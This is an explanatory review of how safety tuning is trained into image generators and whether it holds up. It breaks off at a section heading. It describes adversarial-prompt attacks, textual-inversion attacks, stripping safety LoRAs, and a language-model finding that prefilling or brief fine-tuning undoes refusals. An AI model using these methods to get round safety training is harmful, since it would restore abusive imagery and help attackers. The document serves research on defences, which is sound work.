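# Does safety trained into image generators survive adversarial prompts and later fine-tuning?

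## How image generators are made safe, and three ways that safety can be tested

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Most of the models that safety researchers study are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image remains. The best-known family is Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and change its parameters. Its developers trained it on an enormous set of captioned images from the web that included pornography, gore and hateful imagery. A model trained this way can produce similar images, sometimes when the user hasn't asked for them.

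Developers can filter the training images, screen the finished pictures, steer the generation while it runs, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change (*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2025). Filtering requires a new training run. According to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), training Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed explicit images from its training data, took 150,000 GPU-hours. Screening and steering take little computation, but anyone who has the code and the weights can switch them off.

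Safety tuning attracts interest because it puts the safeguard in the model's weights, leaving no separate part to remove. The term covers any change that developers make to the weights after pretraining (the long first training run) to reduce harmful images. How well the safeguard holds up is an open question, because people can search for prompts that defeat it, give the model inputs that are not words, or train the weights again. Most of the published measurements come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.1 and XL, models from 2022 and 2023 that are far less capable than the image generators of 2026.

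### From noise to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) describes the three parts of Stable Diffusion. A text encoder converts the prompt into a list of vectors. It usually comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller grid of numbers and, at the end, expands the grid back into an image. The denoiser sits between these two parts and generates the image. It takes in the text vectors through cross-attention layers, where each region of the emerging image draws on the words most relevant to it.

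Training consists of damaging real images and teaching the denoiser to undo the damage, in the plain account that Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) give in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*. Take a training image $x_0$ with caption $p$, draw some random noise $\epsilon$, and pick a timestep $t$ that sets how much of it to mix in:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

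At small $t$ the picture is nearly intact, and at large $t$ it is close to pure static. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights, receives the noisy image, the timestep and the caption, and has to guess the noise. Its score is the squared distance between guess and truth, the denoising loss:

$$\ell = \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, p) - \epsilon \rVert^2$$

Pretraining lowers the average of this number over very many images, noise draws and timesteps. That average includes no term for whether an image is appropriate to view.

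To generate a picture, the system starts from random noise and applies the denoiser typically 50 to 100 times, removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. Most systems make two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerate the difference between them. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. The steering method Safe Latent Diffusion applies the same technique in reverse to push the picture away from a concept.

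The denoising error also indicates roughly how likely a model is to generate a particular image from a particular prompt, with a smaller error suggesting a more likely image. Preference tuning depends on this relationship.

### LoRA: changing a model with a few thousand numbers

Updating every weight in a large model takes a great deal of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a shortcut for language models that image-model users soon took up. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, training only those:

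$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The attention matrices in the text encoder of the first Stable Diffusion versions are 768 by 768, so each has 589,824 weights. A LoRA of rank 4 replaces the full update to one of these matrices with the product of two smaller matrices, $B$ (768 by 4) and $A$ (4 by 768). Together they hold 6,144 numbers, about one per cent of the original count, but they limit the change to at most four independent directions. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

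The update $BA$ is added to the model's weights, so it can be undone just as easily by subtracting it. Hu and colleagues present this as a convenience, because a model can switch tasks by subtracting one $BA$ and adding another. But a user can also remove a safety LoRA shipped as a separate file by deleting the file. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose preference-tuning method *AlignGuard* uses rank-4 LoRAs, therefore advise developers to add the update to the weights and release only the sum. Users then can't subtract the update, but they can still train a new LoRA on top with just as little compute.

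### The loss behind preference tuning

Preference tuning is a form of safety tuning that uses pairs of images to train the generator to favour a safe image over an unsafe one. Ideally, the two images differ only in the harmful element. The technique comes from language models, where developers first trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and then tuned the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

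Park, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, give the derivation for the safety case. They assume that every image has a hidden reward, and that the chance of preferring one image to another depends on the difference between their rewards. They then look for the model that earns the most reward while staying close to a frozen copy of the original, the reference model. A constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the tuned model is penalized for moving away from the reference. This problem has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express an image's reward through the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model, so a separate reward model is no longer necessary.

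For diffusion models one obstacle remains. Nobody can compute those probabilities, because they add up every path through the noise that could have ended in the image. Diffusion-DPO, the version for image generators, substitutes denoising errors. In the notation of Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, slightly simplified, the loss for one pair is

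$$L = -\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(-\beta(\Delta^{+} - \Delta^{-})\big)$$

$$\Delta = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c) \rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, c) \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the tuned model's denoising error on an image minus the reference model's error on the same image, with $\Delta^{+}$ for the safe image and $\Delta^{-}$ for the unsafe one. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both $\Delta^{+}$ and $\Delta^{-}$ use the same text $c$, the prompt that elicited the unsafe image, so the tuned model learns to produce the safe image for that prompt.

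Before training starts, the tuned model and the reference are identical, so both $\Delta$ terms are zero, the sigmoid of zero is 0.5, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If the error, relative to the reference, then falls by 0.001 on the safe image and rises by 0.002 on the unsafe one, the difference $\Delta^{+} - \Delta^{-}$ is $-0.003$. With $\beta$ at 1,000, the sigmoid of 3 is about 0.953, and the loss drops to about 0.049. The loss on this pair can't fall much further, so training mostly stops widening the gap between the two errors. With $\beta$ at 100, the loss would fall only to 0.554, and training would continue to widen the gap.

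Park and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 100 to 2,000 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Such values are only roughly comparable across papers because the formulas differ. For example, the formula in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has separate factors for the number and weighting of timesteps, which simpler versions fold into $\beta$.

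The loss rewards only the relative margin. Suppose the error rises by 0.001 on the safe image and by 0.004 on the unsafe one. The model has become worse at both images, yet the margin is still 0.003 and the loss is still 0.049. Park and colleagues ran into a form of this problem in practice. The loss's built-in pull toward the reference model did not preserve ordinary image quality well enough. At low $\beta$, images for harmless captions became unrecognizable until Park and colleagues added another term to limit changes in the model's outputs.

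The margin is also measured only on the training pairs. The formula has no term for prompts outside that set, input vectors that correspond to no word, or the effect of further training. A low loss can reflect either deep or shallow changes to the model, and telling them apart requires separate tests.

Patel and colleagues studied models that other developers had compressed to generate an image in two to eight steps instead of 50 to 100. In some of these models, the noise error no longer tracks how well the model reconstructs the image, and Diffusion-DPO suppressed unwanted content much less effectively. Its success on an ordinary Stable Diffusion model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on that model's fast variants.

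### Concept erasure, the older relative

Concept erasure is safety tuning that makes a model stop responding to a named concept, such as nudity. In ESD, the method of Gandikota and colleagues, the developer supplies only the concept's name. Given a prompt naming the concept, the tuned copy learns to predict the noise that the frozen original would predict when guided away from that concept. Preference tuning instead needs pairs of images. Park and colleagues think this difference is important, because erasing one word leaves its synonyms and indirect descriptions working, while training on images targets the visual content itself. The distinction is less sharp than that suggests, since one variant of ESD leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged so that it suppresses nudity even when the prompt does not mention it. Much of what people believe about preference tuning still rests on experiments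 with erasure, because erasure came first and many attacks were designed to defeat it. The eleven methods that Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) name in their overview of the field in *SPQR* are all forms of erasure or unlearning. There is some justification for applying erasure results to preference tuning, since both approaches adjust a model that has already learned from unfiltered data rather than retraining it on clean data. But the training signals differ, so a broken erasure method is indirect evidence about preference tuning and deserves less weight than a direct test.

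### Prompts, learned vectors and weights

Tests of safety tuning differ most in what they let the attacker touch.

An attacker with access only to prompts can type text and look at the resulting image, as any customer of a hosted service can. An adversarial prompt is a text input, found by search or optimization, that yields images the safety tuning should have prevented. It may look innocent or like gibberish. Some searches need no access to the generator's weights. Park and colleagues used two of these. Ring-A-Bell looks for text whose vectors lie close to those of openly unsafe prompts, and SneakyPrompt slightly alters a blocked prompt so that it gets past a safety filter. Kim and Qi classify Ring-A-Bell separately from attacks such as P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, which use the denoiser itself to guide the search. Anyone can type a prompt found by P4D or UnlearnDiffAtk, but running the search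 requires far more access than a customer has.

At every level, an adaptive attacker optimizes prompts against the defended model itself, while other attackers optimize them against the original model and hope they carry over. When a carried-over attack fails, the defence may be strong, or the prompts may just have been fitted too closely to the original model.

Learned input vectors let an attacker try inputs that no typed prompt can produce. The text encoder keeps a table with one vector for each word or word fragment, and a typed prompt can only select from that table. Textual inversion adds a new vector to the table and adjusts it, with every weight in the model frozen, until the model reproduces a set of example images. In the first Stable Diffusion versions that vector holds 768 numbers, and the search can settle on a point far from any word. In practice the attacker needs a copy of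 the weights to trace the denoising error back to the input, and a service that accepts only text can't take the resulting vector, so the attack is of limited use against hosted products. Researchers value it because the weights never change, so a success suggests that the tuned model can still render the forbidden content when it receives the right input.

Users of open-weight models have the widest access because they have the weights themselves. Malicious fine-tuning is further training intended to bring harmful output back. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless images by someone who doesn't mean to weaken safety, whom Alam and colleagues treat as an unintentional attacker. Their example is a provider who adapts a safety-tuned model to a customer's needs, perhaps by using classical sculpture or beach photographs to train a model from which nudity has been erased. LoRA makes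 either kind of training practical for a hobbyist. In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues expected erasure to hold even when users have the weights, reasoning that their method removed the concept from the parameters and left no filter to disable.

The untuned versions of Stable Diffusion are public, so nobody who wants unsafe images from the model needs to attack a safety-tuned copy. Researchers test the tuned copies as stand-ins for future models whose developers release only the tuned weights.

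### What the numbers count

The most common measure is inappropriate probability (IP), the share of test prompts whose images automatic classifiers mark as unsafe. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced both IP and the usual set of test prompts, I2P, which has 4,703 prompts covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Many of the prompts contain no explicit term. The original protocol generated ten images per prompt to estimate the probability that an image was inappropriate.

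Studies usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an image the classifier flags. Park and colleagues report its complement, the defence success rate. Kim and Qi define an "erasure success rate" that, despite its name, counts images in which the erased concept still appears, so lower is better. Reported rates also depend on how a study counts repeated tries. If a prompt has a 5 per cent chance of producing an unsafe image each time, ten independent tries give about a 40 per cent chance of at least one, so counting any unsafe image in the ten as a success gives a much higher rate than counting each image separately.

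All of these figures depend on the classifier, and three names recur:

- NudeNet detects exposed body parts and labels each one.
- Q16 judges images more broadly. It takes its name from question 16 in a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about content that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety".
- LlavaGuard is a newer safety classifier, a vision-language model (one that takes in both pictures and text). Alam and colleagues adopted it in place of Q16 because of doubts about Q16's reliability, and paired it with NudeNet, a combination that still missed about one unsafe image in nine when they compared it with human labels.

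*Safe Latent Diffusion* itself cautioned that Q16 flags some unobjectionable pictures.

Small differences in how studies use a classifier can change the totals considerably. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) counts 646 NudeNet detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts, but 342 of those are bellies, armpits and feet. Park and colleagues counted only exposed genitals, anuses and female breasts. Gandikota and colleagues, using the same model and prompts, had reported 796 images with exposed body parts. Baseline IP also varies. *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives 48.9 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P with Q16 alone, while Liu and colleagues give 36 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Q16 and NudeNet together. An IP figure is therefore of little use without the untuned model's figure from the same study.

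A broken model can also have a low IP, so careful studies add two measures of ordinary quality. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, and lower is better. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues used an erasure method called UCE to remove 723 harmful concepts at once from Stable Diffusion 1.5. IP on their own test prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.02, lower than their own method achieved. But the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from about 32 or 33 to 3, and the pictures no longer had anything to do with the text.

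## The case that preference tuning on images resists adversarial prompts

Erasure methods such as ESD and UCE try to remove a concept by targeting a word for it, and Park and colleagues object that synonyms get around them. No developer can list in advance every string that an attacker's search might find. Park and colleagues also argue that prompt-based erasure only breaks the link between the request and the image, and leaves in place the features the model uses to draw the image.

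Training on images is supposed to fix both problems. If it changes how the denoiser handles bare skin or blood wherever they begin to appear, the wording of the prompt shouldn't matter, because the model can no longer draw the picture an attacker wants. Experiments can test this by checking whether disguising a prompt helps an attacker little when developers have tuned the model on images, but a lot when they have tuned it on words.

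### Direct Unlearning Optimization

Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which Park and colleagues published in 2024, trains an image generator on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures that differ mainly in the unsafe content. For example, DUO pairs a picture of a nude woman in a forest with a safe one that keeps the woman and the forest. Every unsafe picture also contains harmless things, and a model trained only to move away from this one would get worse at generating women and forests too.

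DUO makes each pair by editing the unsafe picture with SDEdit, which adds noise until only the coarse layout survives, then removes the noise while steering away from the unsafe concept. The second picture has roughly the same composition, with the person dressed. DUO uses this method because swapping the unsafe word in the prompt for a safe one and generating a new picture often changed the background and the person as well.

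DUO then applies the Diffusion-DPO loss to these pairs. As Park and colleagues write it, the loss includes the two noisy images and the timestep but no caption. They also did not train the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the denoiser. Both choices are meant to tie the change to the image's content.

The loss's own pull toward the reference model was too weak to protect ordinary images, which is why DUO needs a second term. It compares the tuned model with the reference model on pure noise $x_T$, the input at the very first step of generation:

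$$L_{\mathrm{prior}} = \lVert \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_T) - \epsilon_\theta(x_T) \rVert^2$$

Park and colleagues apply this penalty only at the highest noise level, where nothing of the training picture is left. At lower noise levels, the penalty would push the tuned model to treat unsafe pictures as the original model did, which would work against the unlearning.

DUO was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ready-made attack prompts: 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, and 200 nudity prompts that SneakyPrompt's developers had optimized on the untuned model. It was also tested against a harder attack, Concept Inversion, which runs textual inversion on the tuned model itself. This attack learns a vector from unsafe example images and places it in front of ordinary test prompts.

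For nudity, DUO's defence success rate was close to 90 per cent against all of these attacks. It changed ordinary images about as little as SPM did, an erasure method known for doing little damage. At a $\beta$ of 250, FID on everyday captions moved from 13.52 to 13.59 and the CLIP score from 30.95 to 30.84. In a further test with UnlearnDiffAtk, DUO again balanced safety and preservation better than the three erasure methods it was compared with. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture.

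The Concept Inversion result is the most interesting of these because the attack uses a learned vector rather than a word, so no list of synonyms could anticipate it. DUO blocked the attack, but the tuned model produced completely corrupted images, whereas under Ring-A-Bell it drew normal, safe ones. Park and colleagues found it hard to stop textual inversion unless the output strayed far from anything resembling a real image, and they recommend a lower $\beta$, meaning stronger tuning, against attackers who can use the model's gradients. The defence succeeded in that the corrupted images are safe, but in theory DUO should keep the scene and leave out only the harm.

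The defence succeeded less often for violence than for nudity, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, even though Park and colleagues split violence into blood, suffering, guns and horror, trained a separate LoRA for each and merged them. It also reduced image quality more. Lowering $\beta$ from 1,000 to 500 raised FID from 13.37 to 18.28. They attribute the difference to violence being a more abstract concept than nudity. If they are right, the argument for using images rather than words is weaker for harms that aren't visible in one part of the picture. Whether a crowd scene counts as harassment, for example, depends on how its elements relate, and each may be harmless alone.

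Park and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that the training may also degrade images of safe things that look like unsafe ones. To check this, they removed violence and then generated pictures of ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam. These pictures changed less under DUO than under ESD.

### AlignGuard: the same idea for 723 concepts

DUO dealt with one or a few concepts at a time. AlignGuard, first called SafetyDPO, covers 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Liu and colleagues presented it at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. For each concept, a language model wrote unsafe prompts and rewrote them without the harmful element, and the image generator generated images from both versions. This produced 23,690 pairs of prompts, of which Liu and colleagues kept 8,000 for testing.

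Each training example therefore has a safe image $x^S$, an unsafe image $x^U$, and the two prompts behind them, $p^S$ and $p^U$. AlignGuard adds up two preference losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^U) + L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x^S, x^U, p^S)$$

The first term trains the model to favour the safe image when given the unsafe prompt. This removes the harm, but it also rewards the model for ignoring the prompt, since the safe image doesn't match the unsafe text. The second term uses the safe prompt, which the safe image does match, so it rewards the model for following the prompt. When Liu and colleagues dropped the second term on Stable Diffusion 1.5, IP on their test prompts rose from 0.07 to 0.16, and the CLIP score on harmless captions fell from 32.32 to 30.78.

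The DUO paper also tests a black frame and a warning sign as $x^S$, which are the nearest visual equivalents of the refusal a language model usually gives to a dangerous request. Training toward a black frame left IP at 0.21 and training toward a warning sign left it at 0.16, compared with 0.07 for the matched safe image. This supports DUO's reasoning about pairs, because a black frame differs from the unsafe picture in every respect, so the pair doesn't indicate which difference matters.

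#### One LoRA per category

Performance fell as Liu and colleagues added concepts to a single training run. They suspected that the task had become too varied for one small adapter. For example, a kitchen with knives is safe, but someone threatening another person with a knife is not. So they trained seven "experts", one rank-4 LoRA for each category, and merged them into one.

The merging method, Co-Merge, runs a sample of unsafe prompts through the model with each expert loaded in turn. At every position in the LoRA, it records which expert responds most strongly to each prompt. If the violence expert responds most strongly at one position for 40 of 100 prompts, and every other expert does so for fewer, the merged LoRA copies that position from the violence expert. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model with the merged LoRA had an IP between 0.04 and 0.09 depending on the category, compared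 with 0.16 to 0.22 for a single LoRA trained on everything. Plain averaging of the experts gave an overall IP of 0.14, twice that of Co-Merge.

The experts are less specialized than their names suggest. The hate expert alone cut IP on sexual prompts from 0.54 to 0.11, lower than the sexual expert's 0.16. Liu and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the categories: violence and self-harm both involve blood, and some hate prompts contain sexual slurs. That would fit the idea that the training acts on visual features. But the language model also had instructions to make the safe prompts positive in tone, so each expert may have learned to favor pleasant pictures in general as well as learning about its own category. The results are consistent with both explanations.

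#### Results with ordinary prompts

On Liu and colleagues' own test prompts, AlignGuard lowered IP from 0.51 to 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 0.51 to 0.12 on version 2.1 and from 0.49 to 0.09 on Stable Diffusion XL. On the I2P prompts, which were written by people and look quite different from the training data, IP on version 1.5 fell from 0.36 to 0.11. On another 8,000 prompts, covering 200 concepts that were not among the 723 used in training, IP fell from 0.41 to 0.06 on version 1.5 and from 0.45 to 0.06 on XL, so the effect extends to new concepts.

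Image quality fell slightly on version 1.5, where FID rose from 69.77 to 70.96, and more on XL, where it rose from 68.90 to 75.20. Liu and colleagues conclude that AlignGuard benefits from more data, but their evidence is weak, because IP was 0.10 with a tenth of the training set, rose to 0.17 with half of it and fell to 0.07 with all of it.

### What the attack results add

Liu and colleagues then attacked the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Ring-A-Bell, SneakyPrompt, P4D and MMA. MMA searches for text that avoids the telltale words but that the encoder treats much like an openly unsafe prompt. All four attacks started from AlignGuard's test prompts. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on ESD-u, the variant of ESD that leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. The table gives the IP in each case, with the results for plain test prompts in the first row.

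| Prompts | Untuned model | ESD-u | AlignGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain test prompts | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| MMA | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| P4D | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

AlignGuard has by far the lowest figures, and the results match the prediction for AlignGuard. MMA, SneakyPrompt and P4D barely raise its IP above the level for plain prompts, and even Ring-A-Bell raises it only to 0.12.

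The other half of the prediction fits the results much less well. If erasure by words were so easy to get around, the attacks should have raised ESD-u's IP well above its plain-prompt figure of 0.22, but three of them didn't change it. Ring-A-Bell roughly doubled it, but also multiplied AlignGuard's IP by about 1.7. So most of AlignGuard's advantage was already present with plain prompts, though the comparison is rough because the attack prompts and plain prompts may not match one for one. MMA and P4D did worse than plain prompts on the untuned model, which suggests that disguising a prompt makes it somewhat less effective.

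The comparison was also somewhat uneven. ESD-u was trained on only the names of the seven categories because it broke down when Liu and colleagues gave it all 723 concepts, with IP falling to 0.10 but the CLIP score dropping to 19. AlignGuard trained on thousands of prompts and images from the same collection that supplied the starting points for the attacks. Its advantage could come from the images, the breadth of the data or both. AlignGuard's loss also includes prompts, unlike DUO's, so it is not a pure case of training on images. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the searches ran against the tuned models or the original one, which affects how much we can conclude from any of these numbers.

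### Later methods and an outside test of AlignGuard

*The Path to Reconciling Quality and Safety in Text-to-Image Generation* (Ruan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests AlignGuard as a rival method, which makes it a useful check on AlignGuard's performance. Across all seven I2P categories on Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard had the lowest IP of any method tested, at 13.2 per cent, compared with 21.3 for ESD-u and 35.5 for the untuned model. On the sexual prompts alone, ESD-u did better, with an IP of 5.1 per cent against AlignGuard's 10.5, and NudeNet counted 62 body parts in its pictures against 137 in AlignGuard's. Nudity is visible in the image itself, so training on images should work best there. The results suggest that AlignGuard's strength is instead in reducing harm across many categories.

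Ruan and colleagues had a different complaint. A method that rewards only safety, they argue, teaches the model that ugly or off-topic pictures are acceptable as long as they are harmless. Their example is Giorgione's *Sleeping Venus*, a Renaissance nude that a safety-tuned model may turn into a poor picture of something else. Their method, T2I-SPO (an earlier version had the name SC-DPO), scores every image as

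$$R_\lambda = R - \lambda C$$

where $R$ measures quality and fit to the prompt, $C$ measures harmfulness, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Within each pair, the image with the higher combined score becomes the preferred one, and the usual Diffusion-DPO loss does the rest. The training data also include pairs of two safe images that differ in quality. With a very high $\lambda$ the harm score decides every pair, and the method turns back into ordinary safety-only preference tuning.

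T2I-SPO reached an IP of 4.4 per cent on the sexual I2P prompts, slightly better than ESD-u, and 17.1 per cent across all seven categories, which is worse than AlignGuard. Under SneakyPrompt its IP was 5.5 per cent, against 9.0 for ESD-u and 12.0 for UCE. Under MMA the figures were much higher, at 30.2 per cent for T2I-SPO, 33.8 for ESD-u and 36.8 for UCE, so a modern preference method and two older erasure methods all produced unsafe images for roughly a third of the prompts. The 30.2 per cent is not directly comparable with AlignGuard's 0.08 under the same attack, because the two studies used different prompts, but it shows that preference tuning does not guarantee a low IP under MMA.

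#### Testing images against words within one method

The most direct evidence on image-level versus text-level preferences comes from *SafetyBPO* (Wu, Zhu and Zhang, 2026), which tested its method with different parts switched on and off. One part sets preferences at the level of text, another at the level of images, and two more add negative examples of each kind. In the supplement, an unnamed baseline model without tuning had an IP of 0.71 under P4D. Text-level preferences alone lowered it to 0.55, and image-level preferences alone to 0.36. Under MMA, IP fell from 0.57 to 0.51 with text-level preferences and to 0.35 with image-level preferences. Text-level preferences also distorted the pictures so badly that Wu and colleagues left them out of the final version.

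This is good support for the view because the base model and the attacks were held constant. But it doesn't show that text is useless. The best version of *SafetyBPO* combines image-level preferences with negative examples of both kinds. Its IP was 0.16 under P4D, 0.075 under Ring-A-Bell, 0.074 under MMA and 0.036 under SneakyPrompt. Image-level preferences alone left all four figures above 0.3, so most of the robustness depends on additions that DUO and AlignGuard don't have.

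#### Few-step models

The methods so far all measure preferences through the noise error, which Patel and colleagues found unreliable in models that generate a picture in two to eight steps. In an ordinary diffusion model, the error in the predicted noise and the error in the predicted picture differ only by a factor that depends on the timestep, so lowering one lowers the other. Some few-step models mix the noisy input back into their prediction, and in those models lowering one error may not lower the other. Patel and colleagues propose a replacement called CePU, for consistency-enforced preference-driven unlearning.

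CePU looks at agreement between steps instead. Let $f(x_t)$ be the model's guess at the finished picture from noise level $t$, and $f(x_{t'})$ its guess from a slightly lower noise level. A good few-step model gives nearly the same answer both times. CePU replaces the $\Delta$ in the preference loss with

$$\Delta^{C} = \lVert f_\theta(x_t) - f_\theta(x_{t'}) \rVert^2 - \lVert f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t) - f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t'}) \rVert^2$$

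so that training makes the guesses agree better on safe images and worse on unsafe ones. Patel and colleagues also add a term that holds the model's predictions for safe prompts close to those of the original. The derivation drops the interactions between distant steps, and they are open about the result being a heuristic whose value only experiments can show.

The experiments cover three few-step models: DreamShaper-V7-LCM, DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo. For nudity, the main comparison is between preference methods and erasure on DreamShaper-V8-LCM and SD-Turbo, using I2P and fixed collections of prompts from Ring-A-Bell, P4D, SneakyPrompt and MMA, none of which appeared in the tuning. The table shows the total number of exposed body parts NudeNet found. The figures in brackets are LPIPS, which measures how much images for harmless prompts changed, where zero means no change.

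| Method | DreamShaper-V8-LCM | SD-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3,120 (0) | 876 (0) |
| ESD-x | 941 (0.18) | 683 (0.05) |
| ESD-u | 648 (0.27) | 33 (0.48) |
| FADE | 57 (0.41) | 147 (0.11) |
| DUO | 301 (0.05) | 98 (0.08) |
| AlignGuard | 217 (0.10) | 16 (0.14) |
| CePU | 130 (0.08) | 6 (0.08) |

DUO, AlignGuard and CePU each removed about 90% or more of the detections while changing harmless pictures only a little. Of the erasure methods, FADE (a 2025 technique that tries to spare neighbouring concepts) did best on DreamShaper, where it left fewer detections than any preference method. But it changed harmless pictures four or five times as much as CePU did. This is probably the best evidence for preference tuning in practice. Erasure can match its safety on a given model, but usually changes harmless pictures more.

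The two versions of ESD complicate the explanation. Both learn only from the concept's name, but ESD-x changes the cross-attention layers and ESD-u changes the others. On SD-Turbo, ESD-x left 683 detections and ESD-u left 33. Part of that drop may be because ESD-u badly damaged the model, but ESD-u also left fewer detections than ESD-x on DreamShaper. Which layers are changed seems to matter, as well as whether the training signal is a word or an image. DUO uses an image signal and also leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged, so its results don't show how much each contributes.

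The noise error was also less of a weakness for nudity than Patel and colleagues' theory might suggest. Plain Diffusion-DPO removed 92 per cent of nudity detections on DreamShaper and 93 per cent on SD-Turbo, compared with 96 and 99 per cent for CePU. The differences were larger when the task was to remove a celebrity's face. On DreamShaper-V7-LCM, a classifier recognized Angelina Jolie in 80 per cent of the original model's pictures of her, 34 per cent after AlignGuard and 19 per cent after CePU.

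### What happens once the weights are public

An adversarial prompt doesn't change a model's weights, but fine-tuning does. Liu and colleagues say that adding the LoRA to the base weights makes the alignment hard to reverse. Their supplement qualifies this with "without re-training", which excludes every form of fine-tuning, and they didn't test how much retraining it would take. Even without retraining, anyone can recover the update to the models in their study by subtracting the original Stable Diffusion weights, which are public, from the tuned ones.

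Park and colleagues also recommend applying DUO before releasing a model's weights, and combining it with filtered training data or safety checkers because new attacks may defeat it. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues tested a tuned model after further fine-tuning. The main experiments by Ruan and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues don't include this test either, nor do the supplementary experiments for *SafetyBPO*.

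The closest thing to a test of later fine-tuning is a comparison by Patel and colleagues. They tuned a few-step model directly, and they also tuned the ordinary model and then distilled it into a few-step version. The results were comparable, which implies that the suppression survived another round of training, though they caution that this isn't guaranteed in general. Distillation is also an easy test, because the new model learns to imitate the tuned one, while a person who fine-tunes a released model trains it on pictures they choose.

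## The case that safety tuning hides harmful content and leaves it in the model

When a safety-tuned model answers a request for a nude with a picture of a clothed person, the picture doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to draw nudes or just no longer uses it for that request. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters, so we should expect a coherent picture without the harmful part in either case. They distinguish "destruction-based removal", which makes the concept itself unlikely under any input, from "guidance-based avoidance", which steers the model elsewhere when the prompt names the concept.

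People who suspect that most safety tuning is avoidance tend to call it shallow. The word has at least three meanings:

- Narrow: the model avoids the content only for prompts like those in its safety training, and other inputs still bring it out.
- Close: the safe weights lie near unsafe ones, so a little further training restores the content.
- Early: the tuning changed only how the model begins its output, and once past the beginning the model carries on as before.

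A model can be shallow in one of these ways without the others. For example, it might resist every input anyone has tried and still become unsafe after a little more training. Failure on some inputs (narrowness) is the main worry for a hosted model, but how little training it takes to undo the safety (closeness) matters at least as much for an open-weight one.

### Early shallowness in language models

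The best evidence that safety training can affect only the start of the output comes from language models. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) defines safety alignment as shallow if it changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens (words or word fragments) of its answer. The aligned model Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 per cent of its answers to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

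Qi and colleagues took the base version of the same model, which has had no safety training, and forced its answers to begin with a refusal. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 per cent to 16.4 per cent when they began with "I cannot", and to 2.1 per cent when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model already continues a refusal as a refusal, so a model can score well on safety after training that teaches it only the opening words.

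To test whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to aligned and base models and compared their predictions at each token. The predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than later. They then gave the aligned models the opening of a harmful answer to continue. As the opening got longer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50 per cent.

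Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mainly affects the start of an answer because human writers don't produce examples that begin a harmful answer and then refuse. Once a model has learned to open with a refusal, it also almost never generates a harmful opening, so reinforcement learning has hardly any chance to penalize what would follow. When they added training examples that begin harmfully and turn into refusals, the effect of safety training extended further into the answer, and the model resisted several attacks better.

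In these language models, safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, and a few weight updates can largely undo it. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples changed its predictions most at the first tokens, and six weight updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent.

### Is there a counterpart in the denoising steps?

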